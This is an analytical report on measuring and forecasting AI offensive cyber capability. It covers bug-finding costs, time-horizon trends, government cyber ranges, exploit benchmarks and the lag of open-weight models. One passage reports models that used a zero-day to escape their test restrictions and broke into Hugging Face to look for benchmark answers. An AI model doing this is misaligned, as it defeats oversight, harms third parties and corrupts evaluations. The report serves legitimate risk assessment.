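Tool A's candidate bugs cost a tenth as much as Tool B's, but its confirmed bugs cost eight times as much because experts spend 900 hours ruling out false alarms. Even if Tool A's candidates were free, each confirmed bug would still cost $1,500.

Precision has improved greatly in some cases. Only about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were real, while independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed, according to Lbath and colleagues. At $150 per check, that difference cuts the checking cost per real bug from $3,000 to $166, a saving that cheaper tokens alone could not have produced.

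The target also affects precision. Epoch AI reports that when Mythos Preview searched curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. If few real bugs remain, even a good tool will have low precision.

Checking an AI's bug reports can cost as much as the search that produced them. Mozilla accepted 22 of 112 Firefox reports from Claude Opus 4.6 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking would add $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability if each report took between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour. These figures are illustrative because Mozilla did not publish the hours it spent.

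Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a model that planned and built its own tests for zlib, a widely used compression library, and reached code hidden in the default build. But models in general still struggle to judge which findings are severe enough to report.

### What the published figures count

The table lists four dated measurements, which count very different things.

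| Date | Target | Model | Attempts | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 53 challenges based on open-source code, with 63 planted bugs | Mostly OpenAI and Anthropic models, in seven teams' systems | 1.9 million model queries | About $152 per successful task |
| December 2025 | 2,849 smart contracts | GPT-5 | One per contract | $3,476 for two flaws |
| April 2026 | The OpenBSD operating system | Claude Mythos Preview | 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 for several dozen findings |
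| July and September 2026 | One known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Generally available models | One successful search reported for each month | $43, then $4.24 |

The first row is from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) compares the $152 with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because the $152 is the cost per task, not per bug. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney counts as a success a proof that a bug exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these. Several teams could also succeed on the same bug.

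The teams spent $359,000 in total and found 54 of the planted bugs and 18 real ones, so each distinct bug cost about $5,000, including the work on patches. A single team might have spent less per bug, since several teams spent money finding the same ones. AI models accounted for $82,000 and other computing for the rest, so free models would have cut the total by less than a quarter.

The second row covers smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. In *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), Anthropic reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two previously unknown flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in simulation. CryptoRank puts GPT-5's cost at $1,738 per vulnerable contract, leaving an average profit of about $109. Two findings are too few for a reliable average. GPT-5 could easily have found one or four by chance, and the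 cost per flaw would then have been $3,476 or $869.

This figure leaves out less labour than the others, because a simulator can check automatically whether an exploit increases the attacker's balance. Real criminals could also exploit the flaws. Four days after the AI found one of them, somebody used it to take about $1,000.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run in the OpenBSD search cost under $50, though that looks cheap only in hindsight. Pesoli and colleagues interpret the search's "several dozen" findings as 24 to 48, so the whole campaign cost at most $417 to $833 per finding. These figures exclude the cost of human checking, and some of the findings may be duplicates or harmless.

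The average cost is also too low for somebody who needs a critical bug. If only the best-known finding would do, the cost was the full $20,000, and spending that much again might not find it. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the bug, a thousand runs find it only 63% of the time. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs, or nearly $60,000.

### Is a bounty a measure of what a bug is worth?

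Whether a search is profitable also depends on the value of the bugs it finds. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) measured that value by the bounties paid for real bugs. It set up 25 open-source systems containing 40 such bugs, with awards of $10 to $30,485 for finding or fixing them. Eight AI agents, each a model with software that lets it use a computer, had up to three attempts at each task.

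In the detection task, an agent received the code without a hint and had to write an exploit that worked on the vulnerable version but failed on a patched one. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the model o3, found five of the 40 bugs, worth $3,720 in bounties, for an estimated $123 in tokens. Another agent using the same model cost $368 and found none, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

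The eight agents' findings add up to $9,700 in bounties, but several agents found the same bugs, and a vendor normally pays for each bug only once. Counting each bounty once reduces the total to $5,825. Agents also get little credit for real bugs outside the test's list, so the test may understate what they found.

A bounty is a poor measure of an attacker's gain because a vendor pays for information about its own product, while an attacker profits from victims. One bug in the test lets a user delete other users' projects on Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Lunary has good reason to pay for that report, but a thief might have no use for the bug. A criminal could use a different flaw, one with a small bounty, against thousands of companies, though the costs of breaking in, collecting the money and avoiding arrest would reduce the profit.

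According to MEXC, the amount an exploit could steal from a smart contract depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time, with no strong link to the code's size or complexity. The flaw alone is therefore a poor guide to the gain. Zhang and colleagues assign no dollar value to exploits and acknowledge that their totals omit the harm from attacks.

### Searches for a bug that somebody already knows

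BountyBench also shows that information alone can cut an agent's cost per success by a factor of 43. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent $203 on the detection task and found two bugs, or about $101 each. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the full bounty reports, it exploited 27 of the 40 bugs for $63, or $2.34 each.

Pesoli and colleagues argue that finding a known bug again can check that a tool still works but does not measure its ability to find new ones. Somebody has already done part of the search, even if the tool is told only which part of the program to examine. Software built to catch one kind of mistake poses a similar problem, because its designers have already narrowed the search.

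The browser test in the table's last row has this weakness. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven generally available models on a critical bug in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The bug was not in the models' training data. In an earlier attempt, the best model then available ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

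The bug was new to the models, so they could not have remembered it. But Xint knew that V8 contained a critical bug. An attacker without that knowledge would also have to pay to search programs where there was nothing to find. Xint sells AI vulnerability discovery, so it benefits from a dramatic result.

Tracking a single bug can also exaggerate how fast costs are falling. The cost of finding it is effectively unlimited until some model is good enough, and then it can fall very quickly. The cost of finding bugs that older models already found may have fallen much more slowly, and other bugs may still be out of reach at any price. Xint's two prices are a poor basis for a forecast, because a tenfold fall every two months would become a millionfold fall in a year.

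### Cheaper tokens or better models?

For one kind of search, the AI cost per success is:

Cost per success = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ chance of success

Xint's drop from $43 to $4.24 could have come from many combinations of lower token prices, fewer tokens and a higher chance of success. For example, the cost falls tenfold if the price per token halves, the model needs 40% as many tokens, and its chance of success doubles. CryptoRank reports that the token cost of a working smart-contract exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Anthropic models, in under six months, but that total also does not show how much each factor contributed.

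The cost of finding a bug can fall because tokens get cheaper or because models improve, and the difference matters for predicting attacks. Cheaper tokens let attackers do more of what models could already do, while a better model can find bugs that an older one would have missed even with a larger budget. Researchers can separate the two effects by rerunning an old model on the same target at current prices. Any drop from its original cost comes from cheaper tokens, and any further drop with a new model comes from better performance or more efficient use of tokens.

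Lbath and colleagues combine cost measurements from DARPA, the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and the security company RunSybil into one series that runs to October 2026. They project that within a few months the decline in cost will slow to a factor of 4.7 a year, or a halving about every five months. They take that rate from Epoch AI's research on how quickly the cost of a given level of AI performance falls.

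The series roughly shows the direction of costs, but its slope depends partly on which targets researchers chose. Finding a planted bug in a competition is a different task from finding an unknown flaw in a smart contract. One source, a June 2026 post by RunSybil, describes reproducing top results from the AI Cyber Challenge with public models and $600. The difference between that and the original $359,000 is not a fall in the cost of discovery, because the later test used challenges that other systems had already solved.

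The projected rate also comes from AI prices, which are only part of the cost of a validated finding. Cutting Tool B's cost per candidate by a factor of 4.7, from $20 to about $4, would lower its cost per finding only from $189 to $171. Better precision or automatic checking would save far more.

### The labour that the figures omit

The $359,000 excludes the work of building the systems, which took teams in the AI Cyber Challenge up to two years. The top three teams won $8.5 million in prizes, or about $118,000 for each distinct bug found in the final. That figure would overstate the cost of finding the next bug, because DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source and others can reuse them. But anyone without such software would have to build it or wait for a public version.

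Published campaigns are probably also more successful than typical ones. Pesoli and colleagues note that well-resourced organisations have strong incentives to publish good results, and that campaigns that fail or overwhelm maintainers are less likely to become public. An average cost based on published campaigns therefore leaves out many of the failures that a budget has to cover.

Attackers and defenders also pay for different work. A defender has to explain the bug and fix it without breaking the product, and an open-source maintainer may do this unpaid. An attacker skips the repair and can stop after the first usable bug, but that bug has to work against a particular target. The defender's average cost per finding may therefore be higher or lower than what an attacker would spend.

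### From a cheap finding to a phone exploit

A smart contract is an unusually easy target because its code is public and a single flaw can be enough to steal the money it holds. Breaking into a hardened phone requires an exploit chain, which uses several bugs in sequence. The attacker must be able to reach the first bug from outside the phone, and each bug must let the attacker do something, such as write chosen data into memory, that makes the next one exploitable despite the phone's defences.

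Suppose an exploit chain needs ten bugs, a validated finding costs $500, and one finding in fifty is suitable. The bugs then cost $250,000. If turning them into a reliable chain takes another $1.5 million of expert work, the total is $1.75 million. Cutting the cost of a finding to $50 lowers the total to $1.525 million, a saving of only 13%. A tenfold fall in the cost of discovery could therefore be almost undetectable in the price of a phone exploit.

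XBOW's six-day Chrome chain suggests that AI is also making the expert work cheaper. Epoch AI considers exploit development the clearest advance in Mythos Preview, ahead of finding bugs. If AI also cut the $1.5 million for expert work to $150,000, the whole chain would cost $175,000, a tenth of the original total. The cost of exploit development would then be a better warning of cheap phone attacks than the cost per finding, but none of these experiments measured the cost of developing an exploit for a phone.

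## How well have benchmark-based forecasts held up?

Researchers can also measure offensive capability directly by giving a model hacking tasks and recording which ones it completes. Since 2025 they have used trends in these results to forecast capability. The forecasts correctly predicted that models would improve, but the best models of 2026 improved much faster than the trends implied, and by December they had solved many of the tests.

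### From a set of tasks to a trend

A score of 60% on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. METR, a research non-profit, instead reports a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculates time horizons for software engineering.

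METR first times several engineers on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of its 228 tasks it had to use an expert's figure instead, for example because too few people succeeded. Each AI then attempts every task, usually more than once, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally METR fits a curve to each AI's results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

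Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A more capable AI has a higher *a*, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical AI with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6, the curve gives:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |

This AI has a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, so horizons are comparable only at the same success rate.

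Researchers plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, the forecast for *m* months from now is *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*). The method includes no explanation of why the growth should continue.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

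### Trends for hacking tasks

In June 2025 the researcher Sean Peters applied the method to offensive security. He found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. The data were thin, because each model had only one try per task and the human times relied heavily on AI assistance. All the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text.

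In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, released a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon grew about 360-fold, from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

Peters's trend gives a horizon of only about 18 minutes for February 2026, when those two models came out. The two studies found similar recent growth rates, so differences in tasks, time estimates and testing conditions probably explain most of the tenfold gap. A test's design seems to affect the length of the horizon more than its growth rate.

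| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

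Lyptus's two figures come from the same study, but a forecaster using the longer period would have expected about half as much growth over the following year.

The horizon also depends on how many tokens testers let a model use. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, and an attacker could get it immediately by paying for more tokens.

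### Two models that broke the trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides the best check on these forecasts because it estimated the doubling time twice within a few months and then compared new models with the trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a suite of short, self-contained hacking tasks. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them. It allowed models 2.5 million tokens per task and reported the 80% horizon.

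In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. The new estimate looked robust because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But it was internal, and AISI's public *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

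Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Starting from that model, the two doubling times give these projections:

| Doubling time | Horizon seven months later, in April 2026 | Horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 29 minutes | Around the end of 2028 |
| 4.7 months | 45 minutes | August 2027 |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026. AISI's suite had six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend at its release, but that could hardly explain the gap between 45 minutes and eight hours.

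We can't tell how far above the trend the two models were. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and six tasks are a very small sample. A model able to solve 80% of tasks of that length would have about a 26% chance of solving all six in a random sample. AISI's estimates for both models therefore have very wide upper error bars. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI also cannot say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

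### The tests run out

Other tests were reaching their limits too. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that the security firm Armadin had dismissed public cyber benchmarks as "useless" by late 2025, after its AI agents beat all of them within four weeks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them.

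AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it completed in three of ten attempts. A graph with one point per model release would not show this improvement between versions.

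Completion of a full cyber range is a poor early warning, because a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can sharply raise its completion rate. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack. Raising that chance from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing the whole attack from 3% to 72%. The average number of steps completed rises more gradually and would give more notice.

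AI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range so far, in December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

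Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research, and unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows domains protected by encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated security software and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models started without a password for any domain and had to gain control of the research domain. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, about three times the five hours in Shanklin's headline, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours.

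### Benchmarks for writing exploits

Two newer benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It gives credit for each stage, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's program. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the other benchmark, ExploitGym, with three partner institutions (Decipher, *Inside ExploitGym*, 2026). Some of these researchers had earlier built CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis with 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects.

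The July scores below come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), and from Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). OpenAI published the later scores, which are taken here from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | ExploitBench | 24% |
| Kimi K3, open-weight | ExploitBench | 32% |
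| Leading US models in July 2026, average | ExploitBench | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench, rebuilt with bugs from the previous three months | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym | 42% |

Because the score includes partial credit, it can hide whether a model managed to run its own code, which is the result that matters most to a victim. The leading US models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did it on none, and its 32% score came entirely from earlier stages.

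OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench because the original could no longer distinguish between strong models. During a test on recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days on its own, SecurityWeek reports. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 59% across ten long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, so this test may also soon be too easy to distinguish between strong models.

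### Did the models already know the answers?

The drop from 100% to 39% could mean that Astra's training data included the older bugs or published exploits for them. It could also mean that the newer bugs were harder or that Chrome's defences had improved. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on flaws that had no public description or fix. In October they ran seven systems in five private software environments. Four contained flaws they had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a protocol variant they had built. Average attack scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.60 out of 1. On 209 disclosed memory bugs, three other systems succeeded in 77% to 96% of their attacks.

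That gap cannot be attributed to memorisation, because the two groups of tests used different AI systems and different kinds of bug, and one gave partial credit while the other counted only full successes. Heldt and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. They also chose software they knew well, so the private flaws are not a random sample. Still, the best systems did not depend entirely on published answers, since Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 on the private flaws and the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.59.

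A cleaner experiment would test one model on two sets of bugs from the same program, matched for difficulty. One set would have become public shortly before the model's training cutoff and the other shortly after. A much higher score on the earlier set would be good evidence of memorisation.

A model can also look for the answers during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running models on ExploitGym without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. The models used a zero-day to get around the restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the benchmark's solutions. Stolen answers would make an ExploitGym score too high, but the break-in was evidence of offensive capability against a real company.

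### Safeguards and missing defenders

AISI and CAISI switch off the safeguards of closed models, which run only on their developers' systems, to measure the most a model can do. Customers get a more restricted product. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in the company's tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a persistent user who made ten requests would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. However, real requests are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

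The simulated networks are also easier to attack than well-defended real ones. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection, but nobody responds to the attack. AISI also had to turn off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the attack easier than AISI had intended.

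Real companies could be easier targets in some ways, because Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems. No human expert guided the models, and AISI thinks that such guidance, larger budgets or better supporting software could have improved their results. The largest gap in these tests is the lack of a team that can detect the intruder and shut it out, but if one were added, the results would depend on that team's skill.

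### How much does AI help a person?

Time horizons and cyber ranges measure what AI does alone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) measured how much AI helps people with limited skills. In this randomised trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, and half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

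The share of participants who completed a whole attack generally did not differ to a statistically significant degree between those with and without AI. On the easiest of three attacks, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference was not significant either.

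The trial was small for detecting such effects. If there were 40 novices in each group and about half of them succeeded, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so a real 18-point benefit could easily fail to reach significance. Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

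The trial's results were already out of date as a measure of what AI could do for a novice when RAND published them in May 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, software that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Participants in the trial had eight hours and used AI as a chatbot, so they had to carry out its suggestions themselves.

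The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. They conclude that anyone who can install the software could now do the same. That conclusion is plausible, but they did not repeat the trial with novices. The challenges also had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include.

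### From the best models to what attackers can get

Many criminals cannot get versions of the best models that lack safeguards, so a forecast about attackers also has to estimate when similar models will become available to them. The release of a similar open-weight model provides a measurable date, because anyone can then remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take it back.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the cyber ranges. AISI concluded in July that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months, the same as its estimate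 of the recent doubling time for the length of tasks models can handle. If both figures hold, open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

Adding the lag to a closed model's release date gives a forecast of when attackers can obtain the same capability:

| Closed model | Release | Open equivalent expected | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 | GLM-5.3 came close on one exploit test in August |
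| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 | Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on three ranges |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 | None yet |

The second row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, released the model in October and published its parameters in November, five months after Mythos 5. In July AISI had warned that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump of April 2026. They repeated it on schedule, so the lag estimate is the most successful of these forecasts so far, although its record covers only two cases. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range.

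The measured lag depends partly on how hard the test is. On an easy benchmark, old and new models may both score near 100%, so an open model can appear to have caught up when it has not. AISI's results are consistent with this, since the lag was longer on the ranges than on the short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months earlier, although it was only five months behind on short tasks.

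A large score gap does not necessarily mean that open models are far behind in time. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, far below the US average of 76%, yet its successor matched a closed model from June within months. When the best models improve suddenly, the score gap widens at once, but the time open models need to catch up may stay the same.

Developers could lengthen the lag on purpose. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive capabilities before releasing it. The model still matched Mythos 5 and so reached the June frontier, though it might have performed better without the curbs. GPT-6 Astra's capabilities would stay out of attackers' reach beyond April 2027 only if every developer able to build an open equivalent held back.

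## Which measures moved first in 2025 and 2026?

AI hacking ability jumped in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, so we can compare the timing of the other measures against that date. A measure that moved before ordinary attackers could obtain similar models, or before attacks increased, might have served as a warning.

### One timeline

The table sets capability events beside the first clear movements in the measures.

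| Date | What AI systems could do | What the measures showed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google's Big Sleep finds zero-days in real software | Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit drops below zero |
| June 2025 | XBOW's agent finds flaws in real software without human help | Peters estimates that hacking time horizons double every five months |
| August 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge final | DARPA publishes a cost of $152 per task |
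| December 2025 | AI agents exploit new smart-contract flaws in simulation | Token cost of such exploits is down 70% in under six months |
| January to March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 finds 22 Firefox vulnerabilities | curl ends its bounty; Firefox's monthly fixes reach four times the 2025 average |
| April 2026 | Selected partners get Mythos Preview | Time horizons exceed their trend; large vendors disclose far more serious flaws |
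| Spring 2026 | | Google cuts Chrome's base reward to $500 |
| May to September 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3, an open-weight model of similar strength (August) | Monthly CVE records average nearly twice April's total |
| September to October 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Britain and Japan report more attacks; three parties report one PHP flaw within six weeks |

The June 2025 date comes from Lbath and colleagues, who rely on XBOW's own figures. Bounty programmes on HackerOne had judged 72% of the agent's 886 closed reports to be genuine. If we count only results that outsiders can check, the date of the first unattended discovery becomes August 2025.

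The right-hand column has no broker offers. The last copy of Crowdfense's list with a firm date is from 4 April 2026, three days before Mythos Preview reached its first partners, so it cannot show how the market reacted.

### Which measures led?

The verdicts below use three reference dates: April 2026 for the best models, August for what attackers can obtain, and September for actual attacks, when Britain's cyber security agency says AI-assisted attacks began to rise.

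| Measure | Best models (April) | What attackers can obtain (August) | Actual attacks (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and time horizons | Coincided | Led by four months | Led by five months |
| Cost per validated finding | No readable signal | Coincided, for one Chrome bug | Coincided, for one Chrome bug |
| Serious flaws disclosed by large vendors | Coincided | Led by four months | Led by five months |
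| All CVE records | Lagged by a month or more | Led by up to three months | Led by up to four months |
| Age of disclosed bugs | Lagged by up to three months | Roughly coincided | Roughly coincided |
| Bounty rules and rewards | Coincided | Led by a few months | Led by a few months |
| Broker offers | No readable signal | No readable signal | No readable signal |
| Rediscovery rate and secret lifetime | No readable signal | No readable signal | No readable signal |
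| Time-to-exploit | Lagged, if it moved at all | No lead of more than a few weeks | No lead of more than two months |

Benchmarks gave the clearest signal. Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Models would have reached the same level around November on that trend.

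Disclosures by large vendors rose at almost the same time. Epoch AI found that high and critical vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Vendors had to find those bugs before disclosing them, so some of the searching must have started before the public announcement. Higher spending on searches may account for part of the increase.

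It is harder to tell when the total number of CVE records moved. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 records from January to April, 46% more than he expected from a February forecast by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit. His comparison uses a forecast of 43,757 records for the year, but FIRST's published median was 59,427, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). Spread over the year in the same proportions, the higher figure implies about 18,800 records by the end of April, and the actual count was 8% above that.

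Gamblin also traced most of the early growth to GitHub and VulnCheck. GitHub was assigning CVE numbers to advisories it had already published, so its contribution does not measure how easily people find new bugs. The large increase came afterwards. Together, Gamblin's counts and those of Lbath and colleagues imply about 52,500 records from May to September, or 10,500 a month, compared with 5,660 in April.

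Google and curl changed their bounties before the autumn attacks, but neither decision shows that attackers had become more capable. Bounty changes therefore deserve less weight than their row in the table suggests.

Rediscovery could be the first measure to change. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as if it were already public. Attackers also tried to exploit the PHP flaw before the agreed disclosure date, but one collision is not enough to estimate a rediscovery rate.

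### How much can one episode establish?

The verdicts depend heavily on the reference dates. If we start from XBOW's unattended discoveries in June 2025, every market measure lags the best models by at least half a year. The reference date for what attackers can obtain, August 2026, may also be too late. In May, independent testers found that 96% of the flaws reported by Aikido Attack, a commercial agent open to any customer, were real. If we use May instead, the lead of benchmarks and vendor disclosures shrinks from four months to one.

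The date when attacks began to rise is also uncertain. Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities was higher on average from January to August 2026 than in 2025, so attacks may have been rising well before September. If they were, some of the measures that appear to have moved before attacks did not.

Chance alone would also make some measures seem to lead. Suppose eight measures have nothing to do with AI, and each first moves in a random month of 2025 or 2026. Each has a 5-in-24 chance of first moving from April through August, just before attacks rose. The chance that at least one does is about 85%.

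Even if a measure had to pass the same test in a second, separate episode, the chance that at least one of the eight would pass both times is about 30%. These figures are rough because real measures influence one another. But a lead of four or five months in 2026 doesn't justify expecting the same lead next time. Economists can check building permits against many recessions, while this comparison has one jump in capability and an increase in attacks that is only a few months old.

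### Scores on the four tests

We scored each measure on the tests from the opening section: whether growing capability moves it in a predictable direction, whether its data are public and prompt, whether it is hard to distort, and whether we can attribute changes in it to AI. The scores are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Measure | Predictable direction | Public and prompt | Resists distortion | Attributable to AI |
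|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and time horizons | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Cost per validated finding | Good | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Flaws disclosed by vendors that name their tools | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| All CVE records | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Age of disclosed bugs | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Bounty rules and rewards | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Broker offers | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
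| Rediscovery rate | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Secret lifetime | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Time-to-exploit | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |

Benchmarks are rated only fair for distortion because models may already know the answers and often become too capable for the tests to measure. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

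Time-to-exploit rates only "fair" on direction because the number of attacks can rise without the typical delay getting shorter. It also rates only "fair" on promptness because comparable figures take months to become available.

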